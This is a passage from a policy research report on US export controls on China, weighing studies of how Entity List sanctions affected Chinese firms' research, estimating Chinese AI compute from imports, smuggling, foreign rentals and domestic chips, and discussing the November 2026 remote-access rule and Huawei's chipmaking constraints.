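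Hayakawa and Yang found much smaller effects. They studied manufacturing and information technology companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges from 2015 to 2022, and matched those that came under the Entity List from 2018 onwards with similar companies that did not. Neither R&D spending nor total income changed significantly. Total assets fell by about 6% in the first year, while government subsidies rose by about 23%. When they tried a second method, designed for policies that reach different firms in different years, even the fall in assets was no longer significant.

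The two studies disagree even about productivity. Hayakawa and Yang found that income per worker rose after listing, whereas Albertson and colleagues found that sales fell faster than employment, so sales per worker fell. This is probably partly because they define a sanctioned company differently. Albertson and colleagues counted only firms that BIS had named, while Hayakawa and Yang also counted publicly traded companies in a named firm's business group, although the licence requirement did not automatically apply to them. Including companies that could still buy American parts would make the average effect look smaller.

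Other studies found that listed firms did more research. Hayakawa and Yang describe three from 2024. Anwar and co-authors and Shen and co-authors found increases in patents or in R&D as a share of total assets, while Hu and co-authors found an increase in the R&D share but little or no change in patents. The R&D share can also rise without any extra research if a firm's assets shrink. A firm that spends 5 million yuan on research and has assets of 100 million has an R&D share of 5%. If its assets fall to 94 million and it spends the same amount, the share rises to 5.3%. Hayakawa and Yang think this may explain the earlier results, although it can't explain an increase in patents.

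Peking University economists Liu, Ruan and Zheng make the strongest claim that being put on the Entity List spurs research, in an early draft titled *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (2025). They studied 46 publicly traded firms that were added to the list and found that R&D spending rose by 195 million to 248 million yuan a year, depending on the specification. Patents rose too, including invention patents, which are harder to get. Research spending and patents also rose at competitors, defined as publicly traded firms that imported the same goods from the United States, even though these firms could still buy the goods.

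The R&D estimate is somewhat doubtful because listed firms already spent far more, an average of 684 million yuan a year against 199 million for other firms. If both groups had raised spending by half, the gap would have grown by about 243 million yuan, close to the estimated effect. The statistical adjustments may correct for some of this, but a comparison of percentage growth would have been more convincing. The draft's main patent estimate has a similar weakness, because it does not allow for permanent differences between firms and listed firms already filed about twice as many patents as others. Liu, Ruan and Zheng's poster on the same project uses difference-in-differences and still reports more innovation at listed firms, so the finding may be right even if its size is doubtful.

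The results for the listed firms' Chinese suppliers are harder to interpret. The draft's summary reports that suppliers' patents increased, but its results section reports a decline and no significant change in R&D spending. The poster reports an increase, led by state-owned firms. Investors expected the suppliers to benefit. When news broke that a customer was being added to the Entity List, Chinese suppliers' shares rose about 3.5% more than market movements would predict, while American suppliers' shares fell.

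### Why the results conflict

Whether a control restricts a product or lists a firm probably matters most. A manufacturer that can't buy an American lathe can still buy American software, sell to its old customers and work with its old research partners. A firm on the Entity List loses access to most American supplies at once and becomes a risky partner for everyone else. If both estimates are right, sales fell by 3.4% at firms that the 2007 rule affected and by 58% at listed firms. A company can easily pay for extra research after the smaller loss, but it may have to cut research after the larger one.

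The studies also count different patents. Liu and colleagues included utility models, a lesser kind of Chinese patent, while Cao and colleagues counted only invention patents. This difference can't explain the whole disagreement, because Liu and colleagues found that granted invention patents also rose after 2007. The rise also makes it less likely that the affected firms were merely copying foreign technology, since Chinese law requires a patented invention to be new to the world.

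The way officials choose firms for the Entity List makes it hard to compare listed firms with unlisted ones. Hayakawa and Yang found that more productive and more heavily subsidised firms were more likely to be listed. Researchers can match firms on these traits, but American officials also consider things that don't appear in company accounts, such as ties to the armed forces. The comparison will understate the harm from listing if a listed firm would otherwise have grown faster than its match, for example because it was about to win a large military contract. It will overstate the harm if officials tend to list firms at the height of their success, when some slowdown would have followed anyway. This is less of a problem for the 2007 rule, because officials were choosing among goods rather than firms, and most importers of lathes had done nothing to attract their attention.

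A policy can also affect the comparison firms, even though it wasn't aimed at them. Cao and colleagues found that listing reduced patents at unlisted firms in the same technologies. If such firms serve as the comparison group, the estimate understates the damage because they were harmed too. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that unlisted competitors did more research, which would make the estimate overstate the damage. Difference-in-differences measures how much more one group changed than another, so it can miss a shock that moved both. For the same reason, nobody can add up these estimates to find the effect on China as a whole.

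Hayakawa and Yang found that the increase in subsidies went mainly to firms whose licence applications BIS presumed it would refuse. Firms that BIS judged case by case built up inventories instead, probably in case the rules tightened. Either subsidies or inventories could keep research going for a while after a listing. Because the subsidies are a consequence of the listing, it makes sense to include them when measuring what happened to the firm. But a study of the recipients can't show what the Chinese government would otherwise have done with the money.

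Private firms drove the response to the 2007 rule, while in the poster by Liu, Ruan and Zheng, the gains among suppliers and competitors came from state-owned firms. State support might also explain this contrast, but the contrast may mean little because state-owned firms made up only about 1% of the observations in the separate estimates for the 2007 rule, too few to show whether they responded.

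The studies also cover different lengths of time. Liu and colleagues followed firms for six years after the 2007 rule and found that patents stayed higher throughout. Hayakawa and Yang followed most outcomes for only one year after the year of listing, when a company may still be using up its stockpile and finishing old projects. Albertson and colleagues found that intangible assets, which include patents and software, fell sharply after listing but partly recovered in the fourth and fifth years. They suggest new patents may explain the recovery, although their data don't show what the assets were. Some of the findings would be consistent if research fell at first and later recovered, but a few years of data on surviving firms are not enough to establish that.

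### What patents cannot show about catching up

Cao and colleagues report that China's patent applications rose from fewer than 140,000 a year in the 1990s to nearly 1.6 million in 2022. That increase is a poor measure of how much Chinese technology improved, because an application shows only that someone believed an idea was new and worth protecting. It doesn't show whether the product works reliably, what it costs to make or whether anyone wants to buy it.

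These gaps matter a great deal in chipmaking. Companies often keep production knowledge secret because a patent would publish it, so a factory could learn a lot without filing a patent. It could also file dozens of patents on ways to make chips without an EUV machine and still have higher costs than TSMC. Catching up also depends on what the leader does, and none of these studies measures whether the affected firms narrowed the gap with American, Japanese or European rivals.

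Adjusting for citations helps only partly. Inventors and examiners cite patents they consider relevant, and an important manufacturing improvement may attract few citations. Changes in where firms file can also mislead. Cao and colleagues found that listed firms filed significantly fewer patents abroad, but they note that a firm that loses its foreign customers has less reason to protect its inventions there.

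Sales, costs and productivity would be better evidence of catching up. The 2007 study found that affected firms' sales were slightly lower than they would have been without the controls and that their profits did not change significantly, which offers little support for the idea that the controls backfired. Research can take longer than six years to pay off, so the firms may still have gained later. Liu and colleagues showed that the firms did more research, which a backfire requires, but they leave open whether it led to lasting improvements in technology or productivity, and they did not show that the firms ended up ahead of where they would have been.

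### How far the 2007 goods resemble AI chips

The 59 categories include jet engines, machine tools, computers, optical fibre, nylon yarn, ball bearings and headphones. Customs categories are broader than the categories in export rules, so the study's list includes many goods that BIS did not restrict, including some headphones. Liu and colleagues mention semiconductors as a prominent example of a controlled product, but their list has no category for integrated circuits. The nearest items are instruments for testing chips, and the 18 dropped categories include optical instruments for inspecting chips.

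Most of these goods were easier to replace than an advanced AI chip. Several countries made good lathes and bearings, and no other government had to follow the American rule. In 2007 a Chinese company that wanted to build a substitute could still buy most of the tools it needed. The controls on AI chips, by contrast, reach foreign manufacturers through the foreign direct product rule, and Dutch and Japanese controls restrict the machines China would need to make its own chips. Large jet engines are perhaps the closest match to AI chips, because very few firms can make them. They were also the most valuable item on the list, at about 1% of everything China bought from the United States, but the study does not report separate results for them.

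The affected firms also used the missing product differently from AI developers. A machine shop without an American lathe can still design parts and try out new methods on other equipment, but an AI developer needs chips to run its experiments, so a shortage limits both its research and its ability to sell a service. The result for suppliers probably applies better to AI, because a Chinese chip designer, like a Chinese lathe maker in 2007, gains customers when an American rival leaves. But equipment controls limit how many of its chips a factory can produce.

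The Entity List studies are closer in time and cover many technology companies, but they measure a different policy. Albertson and colleagues note that their estimates do not cover product-based controls such as those on AI chips. The 2022 chip rules are also hard to study with difference-in-differences, because every developer in China lost legal access to the same imported chips at once, which leaves no obvious group of similar but unaffected Chinese developers to compare them with. Researchers could compare developers that depended heavily on Nvidia with those that didn't, or firms that had stockpiled chips with those that hadn't, but these groups probably differed in ambition and skill long before October 2022.

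## How much computing power have the chip controls denied Chinese developers?

By early 2026 Chinese developers had access to computing power equal to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, and without the controls they might have had another million or two. Both figures are very rough. About half of the 2.8 million comes from chips smuggled into China or rented by Chinese firms abroad, and nobody publishes a count of either. Since 19 November 2026 a new US rule has put access to the rented chips, more than a third of the total, at risk.

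Researchers have mostly tried to count China's chips, because there are no unaffected Chinese developers to compare with. These counts don't show how many chips China would have had without the controls, which is harder to estimate.

### Counting the chips

Chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, converts them into H100-equivalents. According to its *AI Chip Owners*, it divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as about 0.76 of an H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 as about 2.5.

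*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, gives the most detailed count. The table shows his median estimates in H100-equivalents and the ranges he thinks are 90% likely to contain the true figure.

| Source of compute | Estimate | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 463,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
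| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8 million to 4.8 million | 100% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD are public companies and report their sales. Only about 63,000 of the 463,000 H100-equivalents came from chips sold before October 2022. The other 86% came from chips the two companies designed to comply with the rules. In about a year, Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s, each as fast as an H100 at arithmetic. They later bought about 1.5 million H20s, which added only 224,000 H100-equivalents because each H20 has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed.

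The H20 also shows the unit's main weakness. The chip has unusually fast memory, which matters more than arithmetic when a finished model answers users, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for that work. The table therefore understates how many users China's H20s can serve, but it is roughly right about how little they add to training.

For Chinese-made chips, the opposite error is more likely. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of that row, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and others for the rest. Zakaria took the numbers from company reports and Epoch AI's sales estimates, and used the makers' advertised speeds, which outsiders have done little to test. The row is also out of date. It includes 650,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, but Huawei had sold 907,000 by the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*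 (Cottier and Bye, 2026). The higher figure would bring Huawei alone to about 900,000 H100-equivalents.

Zakaria's colleague Nick Corvino tried to check the total by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. In a companion article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, he added up chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, video generation, surveillance and other uses, and got 237,000 H100-equivalents running around the clock. He assumed that chips serving users are busy 55% of the time, which raises the number needed to about 431,000, and added 128,000 for training. Assuming that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, he estimated a total of 2.8 million. The two writers had not compared numbers beforehand.

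This agreement is much less reassuring than it looks. The 20% is close to a guess, and Corvino's own range of 10% to 30% gives estimates from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. He also seems to count idle time twice. The 20% is meant to be the share of chips that are working, but he applies it to a total that already includes idle ones. On his figures, about 271,000 H100-equivalents are working at an average moment, once training is spread over the year. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million, half the published answer.

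A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to another possible check, a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The official's figure equals about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria counts inside China, but about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations.

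### How many chips have smugglers brought in?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate of smuggling than Zakaria's, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two calculations. One starts from court cases and press investigations into chips that left legitimate supply chains, and gives about 530,000. The other multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by how much each seems to sell, and gives about 700,000.

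Known allegations add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about 90% of that total. One is a US indictment accusing employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and the Supermicro indictment explicitly describes only $510 million of servers as reaching China.

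The estimate depends most on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of it, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Before any allowance for false allegations, the known cases would imply a total of about 350,000 if 80% of smuggling had been found, and 2.8 million if only 10% had. The higher total is as large as Zakaria's count from all sources. There is no good way to choose between these rates. A single case can also change the estimates a lot. Zakaria's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro indictment came out.

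Epoch AI and Zakaria disagree more about which chips smugglers carried than about how many. Epoch AI estimates 466,000 chips and Zakaria estimates 378,000, but Epoch AI thinks about half of those smuggled in 2025 were chips from Nvidia's newest generation, each with more than twice the computing power of an H100.

Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, give the largest figure in *No Red Flags*. They say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. They measure the chips by electricity use, which makes the figure hard to compare with the others. A data centre draws roughly twice its chips' rated power, which is 700 watts for an H100 and 1,000 for a B200. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers everything in the data centre, it corresponds to 1.1 million H100-equivalents for H100s alone, or 1.9 million for B200s alone. Both are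 far above Epoch AI's median, but the SemiAnalysis figure includes most of another year of smuggling. The 1.5 gigawatts is also a small part of China's data-centre capacity for all purposes, which *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts at over 24 gigawatts.

### What the trade figures show

Much of SemiAnalysis's data is private, but part of its case rests on public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times more servers by value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending it. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found a similar mismatch with Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports and Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

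Mismatches like these often have innocent causes. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them. If a Taiwanese server reaches China through another country, China counts it as an import from Taiwan, but Taiwan counts it as an export to the other country. The trade category also covers ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues acknowledge both points and say that trade statistics never match perfectly.

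They think the shipments they trace through Indonesia and Malaysia contain AI servers because the prices average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, far more than an ordinary server costs. The average also rose sharply in 2026. They estimate the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If that money bought the same mix of chips as in the Supermicro case, it would amount to about 620,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much in one year as Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. The prices are fairly persuasive evidence that AI servers were moving along these routes, since legal sales of such machines to China were close to zero. They are weaker evidence for the exact amount, because average prices mix different products and customs offices don't always count units the same way.

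Megaspeed is the best-known case of suspected chip diversion to China. The research organisation C4ADS (2026) reports that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, that the press has called it the largest such importer in Southeast Asia, and that its ultimate owners may have ties to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 GPUs, while Nvidia's inspections found servers equivalent to about 86,000. The roughly 50,000 unaccounted for may have gone to China, but the gap doesn't prove that they did, and the lower bound of Epoch AI's estimate is zero.

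The case became a scandal in November 2026, when leaks revealed a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a note from a research firm that specialises in China, describes reports that the Commerce Department had paused its investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted BIS. Huang resigned at the board's request, but Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. The department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organisations to the Entity List the same day.

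Nvidia's board has since set up a committee to oversee national security risks and export-control compliance. The company confirmed that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it held some US licences to do so. Euronews' *Are Nvidia's AI chips still reaching China?* (2026) reports that Huang acknowledged in Senate testimony in early December that smugglers were still getting Nvidia's chips into China. It is now hard to deny the smuggling, but Nvidia's admission does little to narrow the range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

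### Chips that Chinese firms rent abroad

A Chinese company can rent a chip in a data centre abroad, for example in Malaysia, and use it over the internet. Until November 2026 this was generally legal. BIS could have attached conditions to chip exports to stop this, but Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the agency had not done so, probably because officials did not yet see renting as an urgent threat.

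Rented chips are the largest and least certain entry in Zakaria's table. He started from data centres known to serve Chinese companies, estimated a range of sizes for each, and scaled up the total to allow for unreported ones. The biggest single item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ChinaTalk asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say.

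*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a wide range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower limit is based on reported deals, and the upper limit is the compute left after subtracting what American AI labs rent. According to the paper, the true figure is probably close to the lower limit. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, thinks that foreign data centres supply about 30% of Chinese firms' AI compute. Zakaria's figures imply 36%.

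Sources also disagree about what Chinese firms can do with chips rented abroad. ChinaTalk argues that delays in sending data between countries probably make them unsuitable for large training runs. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Carnegie's account is more plausible, because during training chips exchange enormous amounts of data with other chips in the same building but very little with the engineers in China who started the run. China's restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than these delays.

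If Carnegie is right, this renting did more to undo the controls than the totals alone would show. The rented clusters contain Nvidia's best chips, already linked together and supported by the manufacturer. Smuggled chips lack that support, and no one knows how well other engineers can keep a large cluster of them running.

### China's share of the world's compute

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 14%, largely because they count different chips. Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google alone owned about 25%. The 5% figure excludes smuggled chips, rented chips, and chips not made by Nvidia, AMD or Huawei. Zakaria's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes all of these, and is 14% of the roughly 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the world.

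Using customs records, Epoch AI's newer estimate, in *Geopolitics of AI* (October 2026), puts 72% of AI compute since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that China has about 18% of the chips by number, so its average chip is about half as powerful as the world average. The American share was still growing, and reached 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

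These percentages describe a country's whole stock, but a large training run needs many chips in one place, so the best comparison for such runs is between individual sites. Cottier and Bye examined Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, which is probably one of China's three largest. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and worked out from this how much computing equipment each building could power. They then estimated which Huawei chips filled the buildings, assuming that a chip starts work about four months after its sale.

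The Huawei Horinger data centre has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much computing power, which is more than all the Chinese-made chips in Zakaria's table combined. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that Horinger will reach about 104,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

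The comparison between Horinger and Colossus 2 only partly reflects the effect of the chip controls. Horinger runs on Huawei's chips, so its size depends on how many of them China can make, which depends partly on the separate controls on chipmaking equipment. Some Chinese firms also rent large clusters in Malaysia, so they are not limited to the computing power at Horinger. Few American companies could match Colossus 2 either.

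### What would China have had without the controls?

None of these estimates shows how much compute the controls have denied China, because that depends on what Chinese firms would have bought without the controls.

H20 sales can be used to estimate part of the lost computing power. Chinese customers spent almost $18 billion on H20s between 2024 and April 2025. H100s cost about $25,000 each at the time, based on the manufacturer's prices in two smuggling cases, so the same money would have bought about 720,000 of them. That would have provided roughly 500,000 more H100-equivalents than the H20s did. If customers had instead bought as many H100s as they did H20s, at the higher price, they would have gained almost 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The loss is in arithmetic speed, so it mostly affects training.

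Smuggled chips alone could have made up for the lower of these two figures, though they can cost twice the normal price and arrive without support. This suggests that up to early 2025 the rules did more to make compute expensive and inconvenient than to stop Chinese developers from getting it.

A broader estimate compares China's actual compute with the share of the world's supply it might have had:

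Compute denied = s × W − A

The world has about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI compute, of which Chinese developers can use about 2.8 million. How much the controls have denied them depends on the share they would have had without controls. This estimate assumes that factories were making as many chips as they could, so that more chips for China would have meant fewer for everyone else. If the Chinese share would have been 14%, the controls have denied them nothing. If it would have been 30%, the controls have denied them 3.2 million H100-equivalents, which is more than they have now.

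One candidate for s is China's share of all data-centre capacity, about 22% based on Everlyn and colleagues' figures. With that share, Chinese developers would have had 4.3 million H100-equivalents, so the controls would have denied them about 1.5 million, or a third. Across Zakaria's range for A, the estimate varies from 2.5 million to less than zero.

The 22% figure could be too low, because the controls have probably held back the building of data centres in China, which lowers the share. Epoch AI also found that China's share of AI compute has fallen over time. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so the figure could instead be too high, as they might not have been able to pay for 22% of the world's chips.

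The loss has probably grown since these counts. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Meanwhile, Nvidia's legal sales to China have almost stopped. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported 3 million H200s in 2026, China would gain more compute than its own factories could provide until 2028 or 2029. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, so those chips alone would exceed Zakaria's total from every source. The American controls don't explain the whole shortfall, however, because Beijing has refused to let in about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong.

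China is short of chips of every kind. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* mentions an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the entire Chinese AI industry. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* discusses a podcast interview in which Huang said that China already has enough compute to build the most advanced AI, because developers can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. He is right that AI work divides well among many chips, but it takes almost seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic, so the shortage limits how far developers can take this approach.

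### The November 2026 rule

The rule that took effect on 19 November is the first to restrict renting computing power directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping companies from using data centres in other countries to get around the limits on shipping chips to China.

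An exporter now needs a licence for AI chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered firms more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of compute. An H100 is rated at about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or 300 B200s. The rule also applies to firms whose ultimate parent company is in China, and it covers Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. According to Morrison Foerster, data centres that operate together count as one, and a data centre that starts serving Chinese customers later also needs permission.

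The threshold of 760 H100s is less than a thousandth of the computing power that Zakaria estimates the big companies rent. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million hours of H800 time to train its V3 model, and a cluster of 760 H100s could do the same training in about five months. That would be enough for a university group or small start-up, but not for a company trying to keep up with OpenAI.

Exporters also need a licence to send AI chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there high. Qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but the exporter must report the sales. The licence requirement affects smuggling as well as renting, and it also burdens local companies that have no Chinese customers.

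Data centres that were already serving Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about the legality of some earlier rental deals open to challenge. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January.

Renting is in one way easier to stop than smuggling. American officials can do nothing about a chip once it is in China, but a rented chip stays in a data centre whose owner wants to keep buying from Nvidia and so has a reason to comply with American rules. Chinese firms that rented got better chips without breaking the law, but they depended on an arrangement that Washington could end.

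### The first weeks

*Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, projected that Chinese firms' rented compute would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. A rule that stopped all renting by the end of 2027 would deprive them of as much compute as the total Zakaria found for early 2026. The real loss should be smaller, because BIS may grant some licences and the rule permits small rentals. Chinese chipmakers can't fill much of the gap soon, since SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and companies including DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for new chips.

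Rhodium Group projects that in 2027 the United States will have 6 times as much compute installed as Chinese firms can access from all sources. That lead would rise to 12 times if Washington cut off renting and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences. If American compute is the same in both cases, these measures would halve the compute available to Chinese firms. By 2030 the lead could be anywhere from 5 to 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China can make by then.

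Chinese companies soon warned of disruption. On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the loss of compute could make a future version of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop. "It sets everyone back in China," he said. A day later Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might reduce its long-term target for building data centres.

Suppliers and banks have also pulled back. Kok and colleagues report that bankers stopped work on a $480 million loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, and that at least two makers of Nvidia-based servers suspended deliveries in Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in the region, and that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

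The bankers' and suppliers' decisions are better evidence than the executives' warnings. Lau and Wu may well be right, but a company that expects a disappointing year has good reason to mention export controls. A bank that drops a loan gives up income, so it must think there is a real chance that the chips won't arrive or that the tenant won't be able to use them. But these decisions affect data centres that haven't been built yet. Most of the chips that Chinese firms were renting in October are probably still running, and some firms had hurried to sign contracts before the rule came in.

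After only a few weeks, it is too early to tell how much compute Chinese developers will lose. Sellers may have paused shipments only until their lawyers have read the rule, in which case shipments could resume in the new year. More will be known by the February deadline, because by then BIS must decide which existing data centres may keep their Chinese customers, and the owners must choose between those customers and future supplies from Nvidia.

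## Have the controls sped up China's own chip industry?

The controls have probably sped up China's switch from foreign chips to its own, while slowing improvement in Chinese chips. Before 2022, Chinese companies could design decent AI chips but struggled to find customers for them. Now they can't meet demand, mainly because China can't make enough of the memory the chips need. Analysts disagree about how much of the switch would have happened without the controls. This has become harder to judge since Beijing began keeping out American chips that Washington was willing to sell.

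### Huawei after the Entity List

US officials have restricted Huawei for longer than almost any other Chinese chip designer. The company had designed its own Kirin phone processors, which TSMC made, before BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019. Its new phones then lost Google's apps, which made them hard to sell outside China. Sales at home held up, and for one quarter in 2020 Huawei sold more phones than any other company. Then BIS extended the foreign direct product rule, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. Huawei could still design good processors, but no factory able to make them would take its orders. It ran down its stockpile of chips and sold its Honor phone brand, and its revenue fell by nearly 29% in 2021.

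Huawei recovered in August 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made on a 7-nanometre process. The number labels a generation of manufacturing, and a smaller number means that more transistors fit in the same area. TSMC had sold 7-nanometre chips since 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind, but it had reached 7 nanometres without an EUV machine. Huawei shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips between 2023 and October 2026, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. That is a real recovery, although the company sold about 240 million phones in 2019 alone.

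Huawei's Ascend AI chips date from before the US put the company on its Entity List in 2019, but Chinese internet companies mostly bought Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascends in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, when Nvidia will make 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are also much faster. Measured in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, so Huawei would produce less than 4% as much computing power.

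Much of Huawei's growth up to 2025 relied on foreign parts. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip that year, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had obtained about $500 million of TSMC's wafers in 2024 through another company, Sophgo, in breach of the controls. The 910C's sales therefore reflect Huawei's skill in design and procurement much more than the quality of Chinese factories.

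The Ascend 950, which replaced the 910C in 2026, depends much more on SMIC and is a smaller chip. It has about half the arithmetic speed of an H100, compared with about three-quarters for the 910C. Epoch AI expects no Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200 until late 2028, four years after the B200 arrived. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is already almost 7 times as fast as the 950, and the gap should widen to about 17.5 times in 2027.

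*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, while admitting that supply can't keep up with demand. Huawei is also exploring sales in Malaysia and Egypt, according to a 2026 Straits Times article, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

China has the least trouble with the design stage. At least nine Chinese companies have each shipped or taken orders for more than 10,000 AI chips, and Alibaba has delivered over 100,000 of a chip it compares to Nvidia's H20. These figures come from CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, by Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell. But these designers need factories to make their chips, and few factories in China can make advanced ones.

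### Making advanced chips without EUV

A lithography machine shines light through a pattern onto a silicon wafer. EUV machines use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while SMIC's best machines use 193 nanometres. A single exposure at the longer wavelength can't print lines as close together as a 7-nanometre chip needs, so the factory splits the pattern into two or more sparser ones and prints them in turn, with the lines of one falling between the lines of another. Engineers call this multi-patterning, and TSMC used it for its first 7-nanometre chips.

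A machine that has to expose a layer four times can finish only a quarter as many layers a day. Every extra pass is also another chance for dust or misalignment to ruin a chip. If each pass spoiled just 1% of chips, thirty extra passes would spoil about 26%. ASML's best machines would reduce misalignment because they line up successive patterns to within a nanometre, but China can't buy any that do better than 1.5 nanometres, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. A factory can compensate by buying more of the older machines and processing more wafers, so the lack of EUV limits output and raises costs without stopping production.

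Large chips suffer most from defects. If defects fall at random across a wafer, the share of working chips, or yield, is roughly:

Y = e^(−D × A)

Here A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a Kirin phone chip of 137 square millimetres with a yield of 70%. At the same defect rate, a chip of 800 square millimetres would have a yield of 12%. Each 910C contains two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, and the yield for pieces of that size would be about 18%. The 950 has two pieces of about 400 square millimetres each, with a yield of about 35%. By making the pieces smaller, Huawei gave up speed but got about twice as much working silicon from each wafer.

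Reported yields are low. Tom's Hardware reports a yield of about 20% for Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer that competes with Huawei for production capacity at SMIC. Cambricon wants to sell 500,000 AI chips in 2026. TSMC's newest process has passed 60% in test runs, but the two figures may be for chips of very different sizes.

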